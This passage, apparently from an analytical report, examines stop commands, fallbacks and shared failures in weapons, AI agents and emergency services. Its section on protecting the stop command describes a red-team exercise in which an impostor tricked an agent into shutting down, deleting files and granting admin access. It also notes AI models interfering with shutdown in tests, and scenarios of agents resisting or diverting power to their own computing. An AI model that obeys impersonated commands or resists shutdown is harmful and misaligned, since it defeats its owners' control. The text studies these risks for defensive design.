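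The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, applies the same reasoning to off-switches for AI. Its example is driving, which another system must take over after a shutdown. Stopping in the road may be safe enough for one driverless car but not for a whole fleet, as when robotaxis halted in a blackout.

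Electricity grids show how one organisation may need several arrangements at once. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would let AI balance electrical loads without human approval, because people cannot act within milliseconds. They would require approval before AI restores or reconfigures a service, because a mistake could cause major harm. In an unexpected crisis, they would have people set the AI's goals and limits. They base their argument on standards and earlier research, and did not test the scheme.

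They also point to an international technical report on using conventional safety equipment around AI-controlled machinery. A pressure relief valve, for instance, opens at a fixed pressure whatever the AI's output. A weapon could have a similar fixed barrier that stops its gun from firing towards a hospital. Such barriers keep working in conditions unlike those the AI was trained on, but they cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. Sharma and Pursiainen also see a weakness on the human side, since stress and information overload impair judgement in a crisis and people may have to take over when they are least ready.

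### Limits that work without an operator

Some weapons have built-in limits that work without an operator. American nuclear weapons, for example, have a coded lock called a permissive action link. Later versions also lock up after too many wrong attempts, so a thief cannot try every combination. In West Germany, Harold Agnew met a young sentry who was the only obstacle between the pilots and a usable bomb, and such a lock would have added another.

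The lock limits who can start the weapon but has no effect once an authorised crew has armed and released it. Landmines need a limit that takes effect after they are laid, because they stay dangerous long after the people who laid them have left. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty that restricts mines and booby-traps, sets standards for how quickly some mines must stop working. The standards apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and monitored areas.

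No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as a battery runs out permanently. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail, the backup must disable at least 99 per cent of them.

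The battery makes a good backup because its failure tends to be safe. If it dies early, the mine may never self-destruct, but a mine whose fuse needs the battery also can't go off when someone steps on it. The mine still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous. *Amended Protocol II* also bans any anti-handling device (which sets off a mine when someone disturbs it) that can keep working after the mine itself has stopped.

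The treaty came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties. The treaty's percentages are design requirements, so they don't show how many mines fail in mud or frost. Timers also have a military drawback, because they run out whether or not the battle has ended.

### When the machine overrides the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) lets a machine correct a fighter pilot, whereas most override systems let a person correct a machine. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of distraction, disorientation or loss of consciousness. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

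The software compares the aircraft's position and path with a map of the terrain. According to Aerospace Testing International, it warns the pilot of an imminent crash, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and gives control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the manoeuvre but doesn't need to do anything to start it. The system can therefore protect a pilot who is unconscious. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 pilot from an allied country who passed out during a training manoeuvre and survived because the system rolled the aircraft upright.

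The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Each save rests on a judgement that the pilot would have crashed without the software, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of deaths in such crashes is less certain, because the laboratory helped develop the system.

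Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Even if the tests matched real flying perfectly, a standard statistical rule shows that this record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 550. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* projects that this system and a companion that prevents mid-air collisions will together save 25 pilots and 34 aircraft over 15 years. This is the manufacturer's forecast, separate from the record of actual saves.

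The Air Force can let Auto GCAS take control from a pilot because a needless pull-up usually does little harm, while failing to pull up kills the pilot. The ground is also much easier to identify than an enemy. A pilot may occasionally have a good reason to stay low, such as avoiding enemy fire, and can then override the system. An automatic gun has no equally harmless action to take when its crew doesn't respond, so the success of Auto GCAS is weak evidence for letting weapons fire without approval.

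### Backups that fail together

Fail-operational systems depend on their backups, and backups often have something in common with what they replace. Reliability engineers use a simple model to estimate how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that each of two systems fails during a mission, and β the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause and take down both. Then:

Chance of losing both ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

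If each of two systems fails 1 time in 100 and a tenth of those failures are shared, the chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. Two independent systems would both fail only 0.0001 of the time, so the shared failures make losing both about 11 times as likely.

| Main system fails 1 time in 100, with this backup | Chance of losing everything |
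|---|---|
| An equally reliable system, nothing shared | 0.0001 |
| An equally reliable system, 10 per cent of failures shared | 0.0011 |
| Two such systems, 10 per cent of failures shared by all three | 0.0010 |
| An equally reliable system, half of failures shared | 0.0050 |
| Paper cards that fail 5 times in 100, nothing shared | 0.0005 |

A third copy barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Suppose paper cards fail five times as often as the computer but share no causes of failure with it. The risk of losing both is then less than half what it would be with a second computer that has a 10 per cent overlap. These figures are invented, and organisations rarely have enough double failures to measure the overlap, β, themselves. The comparison still gives a dispatch centre a reason to keep a crude fallback even after buying a good electronic one.

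Two dispatch products from rival companies may run on the same cloud service, use the same language model and take locations from the same map feed. If half of each product's failures start in the cloud, a centre that uses both matches the fourth row of the table, and the second product adds little protection. If both products use one supplier's model, a decision to withdraw that model stops both from working.

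Bad data from a shared feed is harder to notice because it may not stop either product. Both then send ambulances to the same wrong address, and staff take the agreement as confirmation. In the earlier example of two alarms, the second raised the chance of a fault from 15 to 77 per cent only because its errors were independent of the first one's. If the second alarm had repeated the first one's mistakes, the chance would have stayed at 15 per cent.

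Adding a second language model to Maven would remove one shared cause of failure, but both models would still depend on Palantir's software, the classified network and the same sensor feeds. The formula also treats failures as random. An enemy who knows what two systems share can attack that part, so a low β measured in peacetime may understate how often both would fail together in war.

Safeguards can also fail together for organisational reasons. Carlucci and colleagues modelled an AI company in which one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the human review of its work and the thresholds for alerts. Pressure to work faster can loosen all three over the same few months. Each change may look sensible on its own, but together they make each safeguard less able to catch what the others miss.

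### Withdrawing a system by degrees

Making a Patriot wait for approval before each shot is one way to partly withdraw a system. The table lists four other steps, each giving up more than the one before, and what each requires in advance.

| Step | What remains | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle the system | Every function, at lower speed or volume | An adjustable limit and a way to handle the queue |
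| Remove one capability | All the other functions | Separate permissions for each capability |
| Revert to an earlier version or simpler model | Most functions, perhaps less well | A tested older version that can read current data |
| Hand over to people | The essential task, at human speed | Trained staff, procedures and up-to-date records |

Throttling helps when people can't check a system's work as fast as it acts. Published accounts from AI developers suggest that a person reviews a flagged agent session roughly 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 more actions in that time, while one limited to an action a minute would take 30. Carlucci and colleagues recommend slowing an agent or holding back its output until the reviewers catch up. An ambulance service can delay reports this way but not emergency calls, because callers in the queue may be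 dying.

Disabling one capability makes sense when staff can locate the fault. A headquarters that distrusts its language model could block the model's proposed courses of action but keep the map and the computer-vision labels. This works only if the designers separated those functions. One of the open research questions Song and colleagues list is how to isolate a compromised component while keeping critical functions running.

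Updates can make it impossible to revert to an earlier version without anyone noticing. The old software may not be able to read records that the new version has changed, or its permission to run on the network may have expired. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that a deployment "must not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent safe system rollback" or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears, the company should restore its ability to stop the system before the system does any more safety-relevant work.

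An operational dependency can arise simply from dropping a procedure, as when the Marines gave up manual situation reports for Maven. Taken literally, the proposed rule would forbid any missile defence that has no substitute, because nobody can shut it down safely during an attack. A more workable reading is that commanders should arrange cover from another battery before an attack. Under that reading, the rule gives no guidance where no other battery exists.

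Somebody also needs the authority to take each step. Published AI safety frameworks mention falling back to a weaker trusted model or a human-led process, but Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find who would order it. They did find a named executive role with authority to widen the use of a model before a full audit. Companies may have privately assigned someone the job of narrowing use.

The analysis is also limited because it describes a generic company from public documents and because a language model helped generate its failure scenarios, though the researchers then checked them. It does not estimate how often each failure happens, so it is best used as a list of things to check before relying on a system.

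### Protecting the stop command

Anyone who can send a convincing stop command can disable the system. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this during a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, files and access to Discord, a messaging service.

A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and made privileged requests. In the original channel, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. There it accepted the name and complied with orders to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

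Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but might not carry over to other services. Any agent that relies on how people present themselves, without cryptographic or multi-factor authentication, remains open to impersonation. Their exercise shows that the attack is possible, but it used too few agents, on settings too loose, to show how often the attack would work against a hardened military system.

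A stop command can also reach an agent indirectly. In another trial, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a shared document of rules, then edited it. The agent then tried to get other agents to shut down. Checking that a message comes from a known colleague or a trusted agent is therefore not enough if someone has already manipulated the sender.

Attackers have also targeted conventional safety equipment. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that people discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If it had worked as intended, the operators might have kept running the plant without knowing they had lost their last protection.

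Stronger authentication brings back the always/never problem. A password keeps an impostor from switching off an air defence battery, but it can also delay a genuine officer who has lost the code. Treating local and remote commands differently can reduce this conflict. A physical switch inside a guarded control room can work without a password, because the guards already control who reaches it. A remote command needs a digital signature and a number valid only once, so that an enemy can't record an order and send it again.

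An enemy can also jam the channel to keep a genuine stop command from arriving. Designers can counter this by making the system run only while it keeps receiving a signed "continue" message, so that jamming stops it. That is a sensible default for a survey drone, but it would let an attacker shut down a missile defence by jamming its channel.

Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the control that stops a model has to be outside it, where the model cannot change it. Even an external command may go to the wrong copy of an agent, or arrive after other software has acted on the agent's output. A program that the agent started may keep running, and an old access credential may still work after an operator changes the permissions. Carlucci and colleagues recommend having a second way to stop the system, such as cutting off the network or the computers it runs on. Operators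 need to check afterwards that the activity has ended.

### How a stop fails even when someone has planned it

Perez groups the problem into six scenarios. Some are hypothetical, while others come from experiments or documented behaviour.

| Scenario | What happens | Why the stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| The liquidated portfolio | An agent sells investments faster than their owner can read the confirmations. | The harm comes too fast, and reversing the trades is slow and incomplete. |
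| The kitchen fire | An agent lets an oven overheat while only a child is present. | The child has no account, and the system has no physical stop that anyone can use. |
| The desalination plant | An agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down a country's main water supply. | Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, and people have no other supply. |
| The dual-use catastrophe | A system gets round a safeguard and uses a model's dangerous capabilities to cause mass harm. | Proof may become scarcer as the danger grows, and the system may resist. |
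| The drifting assistant | An assistant strays from its task through a series of reasonable-looking steps. | No single step seems serious enough to justify a stop. |
| The unstable approach | A pilot continues a landing that the rules say to abandon. | The pilot has a way to stop but doesn't use it. |

The remedies can conflict. A stop that anyone can press would help the child in the kitchen, but on a public network it would also help the Discord impostor. A throttle would give the investor time to react but do nothing about an agent that drifts slowly. Perez cites an experiment on drift in which a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Such a monitor could trigger a throttle or a human check while a full stop would still be hard to justify.

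The desalination case is the closest to losing a dispatch system or an air defence network, because the damage continues after the faulty system stops. A partial real-world parallel, which involved no AI, occurred in early September 2026, when a bloom of microscopic organisms shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Stored water or another source could have helped maintain the supply, but a better stop button would not have.

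An extra switch would not help with the unstable approach either. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Auto GCAS goes further and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, which is possible because pulling up is nearly always safe. Designers have no comparably safe action to automate for an air defence crew that ignores a warning during an attack.

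## Combat cases: defences switched off and defences left on

Crews have mistakenly left working defences on standby when a missile arrived, or left them running when they then fired at friendly aircraft. The table lists the best-documented cases, plus one from 2026 in which the AI was a chatbot rather than a weapon.

| Case | State of the system | Who chose it, and why | Time available | Deaths |
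|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Sheffield, 1982 | Warning receiver blinded | The crew, as a side effect of using a satellite link | A few minutes | 20 |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Phalanx on standby | The watch, who expected the aircraft to fly past | About 4 minutes | 37 |
| INS Hanit, 2006 | Radar and missile defences partly off | A junior officer, who saw no threat | No public figure | 4 |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | On for about 100 hours without a restart | The Army, which set no time limit | Days | 28 |
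| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | On, with a crew deciding to fire | The crew, who thought a missile was attacking them | About a minute | 2 |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Back from standby, in automatic mode | An officer preparing for a missile attack | Seconds | 1 |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | On, with the captain deciding to fire | The captain, who took friendly jets for missiles | About a minute | 0 |
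| Chinese ship, 2026 | False AI-assisted intelligence in circulation | Officials, who took it for an ordinary report | Until shortly before boarding | 0 |

Apart from the chatbot, these systems ran essentially on fixed rules, so the cases are better evidence about crews, controls and orders than about how machine learning fails.

### Three ships with their defences down

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine jets hit the British destroyer Sheffield with an Exocet, a sea-skimming missile, killing 20 people. Sheffield had a receiver that could pick up an attacking aircraft's radar, but the ship was transmitting by satellite at the time, and the transmission drowned out the receiver. The crew lost the receiver as a side effect of using the satellite link, not because anyone had decided to disable it.

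The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found many other failures. The officer in charge of air defence had left the operations room, the crew did not go to action stations after a sister ship's warning, and nobody fired chaff, the clouds of metallised strips that draw a missile's radar away. Given these failures, a working receiver might not have saved the ship.

The American frigate Stark had much more time to see its attacker coming. On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocets at it in the Persian Gulf. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute in a report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released with his opinions blacked out. Below, "watch officer" means the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's combat centre in the captain's absence.

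| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain tells the watch officer to keep a close eye on an Iraqi jet heading south. |
| 20:50 | The sailor who operates Phalanx goes to the toilet. A senior technician agrees, but nobody tells the watch officer. |
| 21:03 | The jet is 43 nautical miles away. A radar operator asks to send a radio warning, and the watch officer answers, "No, wait". |
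| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody in the combat centre notices. |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile. The watch officer notices the turn and has someone call the captain, who can't be found. |
| 21:08 | The jet fires again. The crew radio two warnings, and a sailor arms the chaff launchers in about 45 seconds. |
| 21:09 | A lookout reports a missile, but the call never reaches the watch officer. Both missiles hit, less than a minute apart. |

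Phalanx stayed on standby throughout, and the ship fired nothing. The crew had four minutes from the jet's turn and two from the first launch. Either was plenty of time to change a gun's setting, but the time was much tighter because the crew also had to notice the threat, find a missing operator and fill the weapons control officer's post, which was also vacant. The ship's second-in-command had sat down in that officer's seat while waiting to discuss paperwork, and an officer had to ask him to get up.

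The crew also disagreed about the ship's readiness condition. The captain, Glenn Brindel, believed he had set "III Yellow", while the watch officer and two others believed it was "III White". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the weapons control officer had not prepared his console, which controlled the guns and missiles, because he thought the ship was at White.

After frequent false alarms, the operator of the equipment that detects missile radar had also silenced its audible alarm, which he said went off too easily and distracted him from other work. This removed one of the few ways the crew might have learned of the launch.

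### What the Stark's gun could have done

Brindel gave a different account three days after the attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said that the ship's defences were fully operational and that the crew were switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp found that nobody had taken it out of standby. In the Naval Institute's account, which differs from both, the watch officer switched the gun from off to standby at about 21:08. Sharp's version deserves the most weight because he questioned the crew under formal procedures and checked their accounts against radio recordings, whereas Brindel spoke before the hearings began.

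Sharp concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship from even the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That judgement covers the whole system, including the ship's missiles, chaff and radar, so it does not establish that switching the Phalanx gun to automatic would have saved the 37 people who died. The missiles approached near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. An intermittent wiring fault had caused one of the gun's tests to fail, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March, partly because they wrongly thought they could do so only in an approved gunnery area.

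Brindel kept the gun out of automatic because it might shoot at friendly aircraft flying low. The Naval Institute counts 330 missions that Iraq flew against shipping in the previous nine months, which struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Expecting this jet to fly past was a mistake, though similar guesses had been right for months.

Whether automatic fire is the safer setting depends on how likely a mistaken shot is and how many people it would kill. For a rough calculation, suppose that automatic fire would have stopped the attack half the time, saving 18.5 lives on average, and that one such mission in 330 ends in an attack on an American ship. Automatic fire then saves about 0.056 lives per mission. If a mistaken shot kills two airmen, automatic fire is safer if the chance of one is below about 1 in 36 per mission. If it kills 290 people in an airliner, the chance must be below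 about 1 in 5,200. The 1 in 330 figure is based on a single attack, and many of the missions probably came nowhere near an American ship, so the true thresholds could be very different.

The Navy changed its rules on when to fire after the attack on the Stark. In July 1988, in the same waters, the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the aircraft was diving, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing. Memories of the Stark may have made the crew quicker to fire, but the two incidents alone can't establish that they did.

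Crews also had an option between leaving the gun on automatic all day and leaving it on standby all day. Three days before the Stark attack, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. These steps readied the ship to fire while the crew still had time to think. The jet never turned towards the ship, so nobody knows whether they deterred it. The Naval Institute argues that the Stark's watch officer should likewise have switched Phalanx to automatic once the jet turned in.

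That option requires a warning, and the crew of the Israeli corvette Hanit received none. On 14 July 2006, the ship was enforcing a blockade ten nautical miles off Beirut when Hezbollah hit it with a missile fired from the shore, killing four sailors. A junior officer had shut down the main radar and parts of the missile defence without telling the captain, because he believed the ship faced no threat. Israel's navy reprimanded the captain and four other officers.

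The officer was only partly to blame for his belief. Israeli military investigators found that the navy already held information suggesting that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, and one intelligence officer had reportedly raised the danger that morning, but no warning reached Hanit or the other ships. A crew that sets its defences to match the threat relies on whoever estimates that threat to pass the estimate on.

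### Patriot in 2003 and the order to stand by

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a crew in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the jet did not respond to the battery's electronic identification signal. The crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators blamed overly broad classification rules, the crew's training, the battery's isolation from other units and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

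About a day later, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but hurt no one. Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for much of its history, studied the shootdowns and later wrote about them. On 2 April, a battery's screen showed what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer told the crew to make the launchers ready, apparently so that they could fire if necessary. But the battery's computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without further human action. The target was a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

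The crew had two separate controls, and "standby" applied to only one of them. The launchers could be on standby or ready, and the computer could either wait for a person's approval or fire automatically. The system could fire by itself only when the launchers were ready and the computer was on automatic. While the launchers were on standby, the computer's setting had no visible effect, so nobody had much reason to check it. The computer was on automatic, so making the launchers ready let the system fire without approval.

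Designers could prevent this accident by making a battery return to approval mode whenever it leaves standby, though this would add a step when a real ballistic missile is approaching. Armies could also write the order to cover both controls and have crews read the firing mode aloud before readying the launchers. Either remedy would apply equally to newer AI systems, because the accident came from the layout of the controls and the wording of an order, not from how the software identified its target.

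Approval mode would not have solved everything. A person decided to shoot at the Tornado based on the machine's wrong classification, with about a minute to question it. Keeping a human in the loop reduces the harm from a faulty system only if that person has an independent way to tell that the system is wrong.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the battery's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended more human control over firing. Hawley was more sceptical that adding people alone would help. He argued that operators need much deeper training before they can supervise the system meaningfully, because they watch for long stretches and then have only a few seconds to decide. Psychologists have tested Hawley's claim in laboratories.

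### A restored system that the crew trusted too much

The US Navy repeated parts of this history in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Truman from missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share what they are tracking, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Investigators found that the crew acted on an "expectation and false belief" that the network and the identification equipment were working properly. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and two returning F/A-18s appeared as "unknown".

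Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the ship fired a missile at each of them. The first shot down its target, whose crew ejected and survived. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target while an airman had a hand on the ejection handle. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

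A military lawyer was the first person outside the cruiser to see that something was wrong, after noticing friendly "blue" markings on a supposed enemy missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. An immediate order would probably have been too late for the first jet, but the delay left the third in danger. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", in findings quoted by The Washington Times (2025).

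The Gettysburg fired more than two hours after the outage ended, so the outage alone does not explain the firing. Once the system was back, people had to work out which of their information was reliable. The hidden problem after standby was the firing mode in the Patriot case and the quality of the picture on the screen in the Gettysburg case. Both cases suggest that restoring a system needs its own procedure, in which someone checks known friendly aircraft against the display before anyone relies on it.

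### Dhahran and the missing restart

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours and did not fire at the missile. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. Switching the battery off for a minute would have reset it.

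The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on each count. That is trivial for an hour. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error came to 0.34 seconds:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

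A Scud travels at roughly 1,700 metres per second, so it moves nearly 600 metres in that time. Patriot's radar confirms a target by predicting where it will be next and searching there. Because the clock was wrong, the radar searched the wrong patch of sky, found nothing and dropped the target.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero. Restarting it every eight hours would have put the battery out of operation for about 0.3 per cent of the time, and cover from a neighbouring battery during those gaps would have reduced the danger further.

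On 11 February, Israeli users warned the Army that accuracy declined after eight hours of continuous running. Army officials assumed that American crews did not run their batteries long enough for this to matter. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they told crews that very long running times could cause trouble, without saying how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

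The rule for stopping a system once the chance of a fault passes a threshold would not have helped this crew, because nothing on their screens suggested a fault. They needed a scheduled restart, which does not depend on anyone suspecting a fault. It is less certain that a restart would have saved the 28 soldiers, since analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot destroyed in that war, and a battery with an accurate clock could also have missed.

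Today's AI has only a partial equivalent. An AI agent that has worked for hours may accumulate mistaken notes and assumptions, and restarting it can clear them. But a restart doesn't fix a mistake the model learned in training, because the restart loads the same model.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the claim was false and that AI had helped produce it.

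Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the most detailed summary of the CNN story. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

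The military was preparing to seize the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. Nobody died. CNN did not name the officials who caught the error, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that nobody has explained how they caught it. Designers of safeguards would most like to know whether it was a lucky hunch or a routine check that an organisation could repeat.

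Switching off the chatbot at that stage would have achieved nothing. Somebody had to recall the report and stop the people acting on it, as with target lists that staff have already sent out from Maven. A label showing which claims came from a chatbot would have given readers a reason to check sooner. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that different parts of the government use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking their output.

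Everything public about the case comes from CNN's unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Keating calls it an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but it is hard to be sure without knowing what the analyst checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI. She thinks AI makes people more confident while showing them less of where the information came from.

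On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data was the probable cause and that Maven's role remains in question. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This check could catch an old address, but it would help less with a new report that was wrong from the start.

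### Why the cases don't give a rate

The deaths in the table don't show that standby is more dangerous than automatic fire. Navies hold an inquiry when a missile hits a ship on standby, but not when a ship spends a quiet night on standby or when that setting keeps a gun from shooting at a friendly helicopter. The disasters on record could therefore have occurred whether standby is nearly always the right setting or often the wrong one.

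Patriot's rate of friendly fire in 2003 depends on whether one counts engagements or sorties. According to the Defense Science Board, batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, killed people on its own side, but this happened in only about one sortie in 20,000. A commander deciding whether to trust the next launch should worry about the 18 per cent, while a pilot planning a flight might take some comfort from the 1 in 20,000. Neither figure gives the chance that a battery on automatic will make a mistake in the next hour, because nobody has published how many hours the batteries spent in each mode.

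Investigators also work backwards from a known result. The Iraqi jet's turn at 21:05 looks unmistakable to anyone who knows that it fired two minutes later, but much less so to someone who had watched similar flights pass all spring. Investigators can still establish the mechanism with some confidence when recordings and several witnesses agree, as they do about the Stark's empty seats. They can be less confident about what would have happened with the gun switched on.

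To produce better figures, armed forces would need to log every change of mode, how long each system spent in each mode, and each time a crew nearly fired at the wrong target or nearly failed to fire at the right one. Many modern systems probably record some of this already, but no armed force appears to publish it.

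## Outages in emergency services and hospitals

Armed forces publish little about how often their systems fail, but emergency services log their calls and hospitals record every death. When computers at an emergency service or hospital fail without warning, researchers can use these records to compare the people affected with similar people who weren't. This is called a natural experiment because an accident or a crime, rather than a researcher, determined who was affected.

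| Outage | What went wrong | How long | Fallback | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London ambulances, 1992 | New dispatch software lost track of ambulances, then crashed nine days later | Two days, then a second failure | Partly manual dispatch, then pen and paper | Callers waited about 10 minutes for an answer at the worst point |
| US 911 calls, 2014 | A counter reached its limit | Up to 6 hours | A second routing site, used only at the end | Over 6,600 lost calls, no known deaths |
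| US hospitals, 2016–2021 | Ransomware | Up to 3 weeks | Paper records and neighbouring hospitals | About 1.3 extra deaths per 100 older patients already admitted |
| London ambulances, 2017 | A database clogged up | About 6 hours | Paper cards | One death after a possible delay |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Ransomware at a blood-testing company | Months | Slower manual testing | One death in which a late result played a part |
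| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty security update | Hours to days | Paper, telephones and other call centres | No reliable count |
| Waymo, 2025 | A power cut set off too many requests for human help | About 6 hours before the company suspended service | Staff and responders moved cars by hand | An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes |

Only the Waymo cars relied on modern AI. The other cases involve ordinary software.

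### The counter that stopped 911

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, a routing site in Colorado stopped passing emergency calls to 81 call centres in seven American states. Intrado, the company that ran the site, used software that numbered the calls going out over one older type of telephone line, up to a maximum that programmers had set. When the counter reached that maximum, the software stopped assigning lines to calls.

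*April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), an investigation by the US communications regulator, the FCC, found that 11.3 million people were at risk of not getting through to 911 and that more than 6,600 calls failed. In the three states with detailed figures, 88 per cent of attempted calls failed. Investigators believed that nobody had died, but they counted calls and did not trace what happened to each caller. The FCC said the missed calls reportedly included ones about a heart attack, an overdose and a break-in. It later reached settlements of $16 million with the telephone company CenturyLink and $1.4 million with Intrado.

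Intrado had a working backup site in Miami throughout the outage. Staff took six hours to switch to it because they didn't know what had failed, and the switch then restored service almost at once. The first alarms came an hour after the counter stopped, and the monitoring software labelled them "low level". An unrelated 911 outage in Oregon then led engineers to look in the wrong place. Call-centre staff in some California counties learned of the outage only when the regulator's investigators contacted them.

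The usual fallback, sending calls to a neighbouring call centre, would often have failed too, because many neighbours depended on the same site in Colorado. Washington State's older network had about ten routing switches inside the state, but its replacement depended on two sites, in Colorado and Florida. The change saved money but let one fault affect every county.

Intrado later raised the counter's limit, made failed calls go to the other site automatically, and added an alarm for any sharp fall in the share of calls that get through. The alarm is the most useful of these changes for AI tools because it can catch a fault nobody predicted. Suppose a hospital's sepsis software normally raises 30 alerts a day at random times. Six hours without an alert would happen by chance only about once in 1,800 such periods, so staff should check whether the software is still working. An earthquake warning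 system may go months without a real alarm, so its operators need regular test messages instead.

A far wider outage began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians often had to restart the crashed machines one at a time and delete a file. Some American 911 centres had problems, and hospitals postponed operations. Tully and colleagues (2025), who monitored hospitals' online services from outside, found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. CrowdStrike disputed their method, and the study did not measure harm to patients. A hospital's spare computers could have crashed too if they ran the same security software.

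### When paper works and when it doesn't

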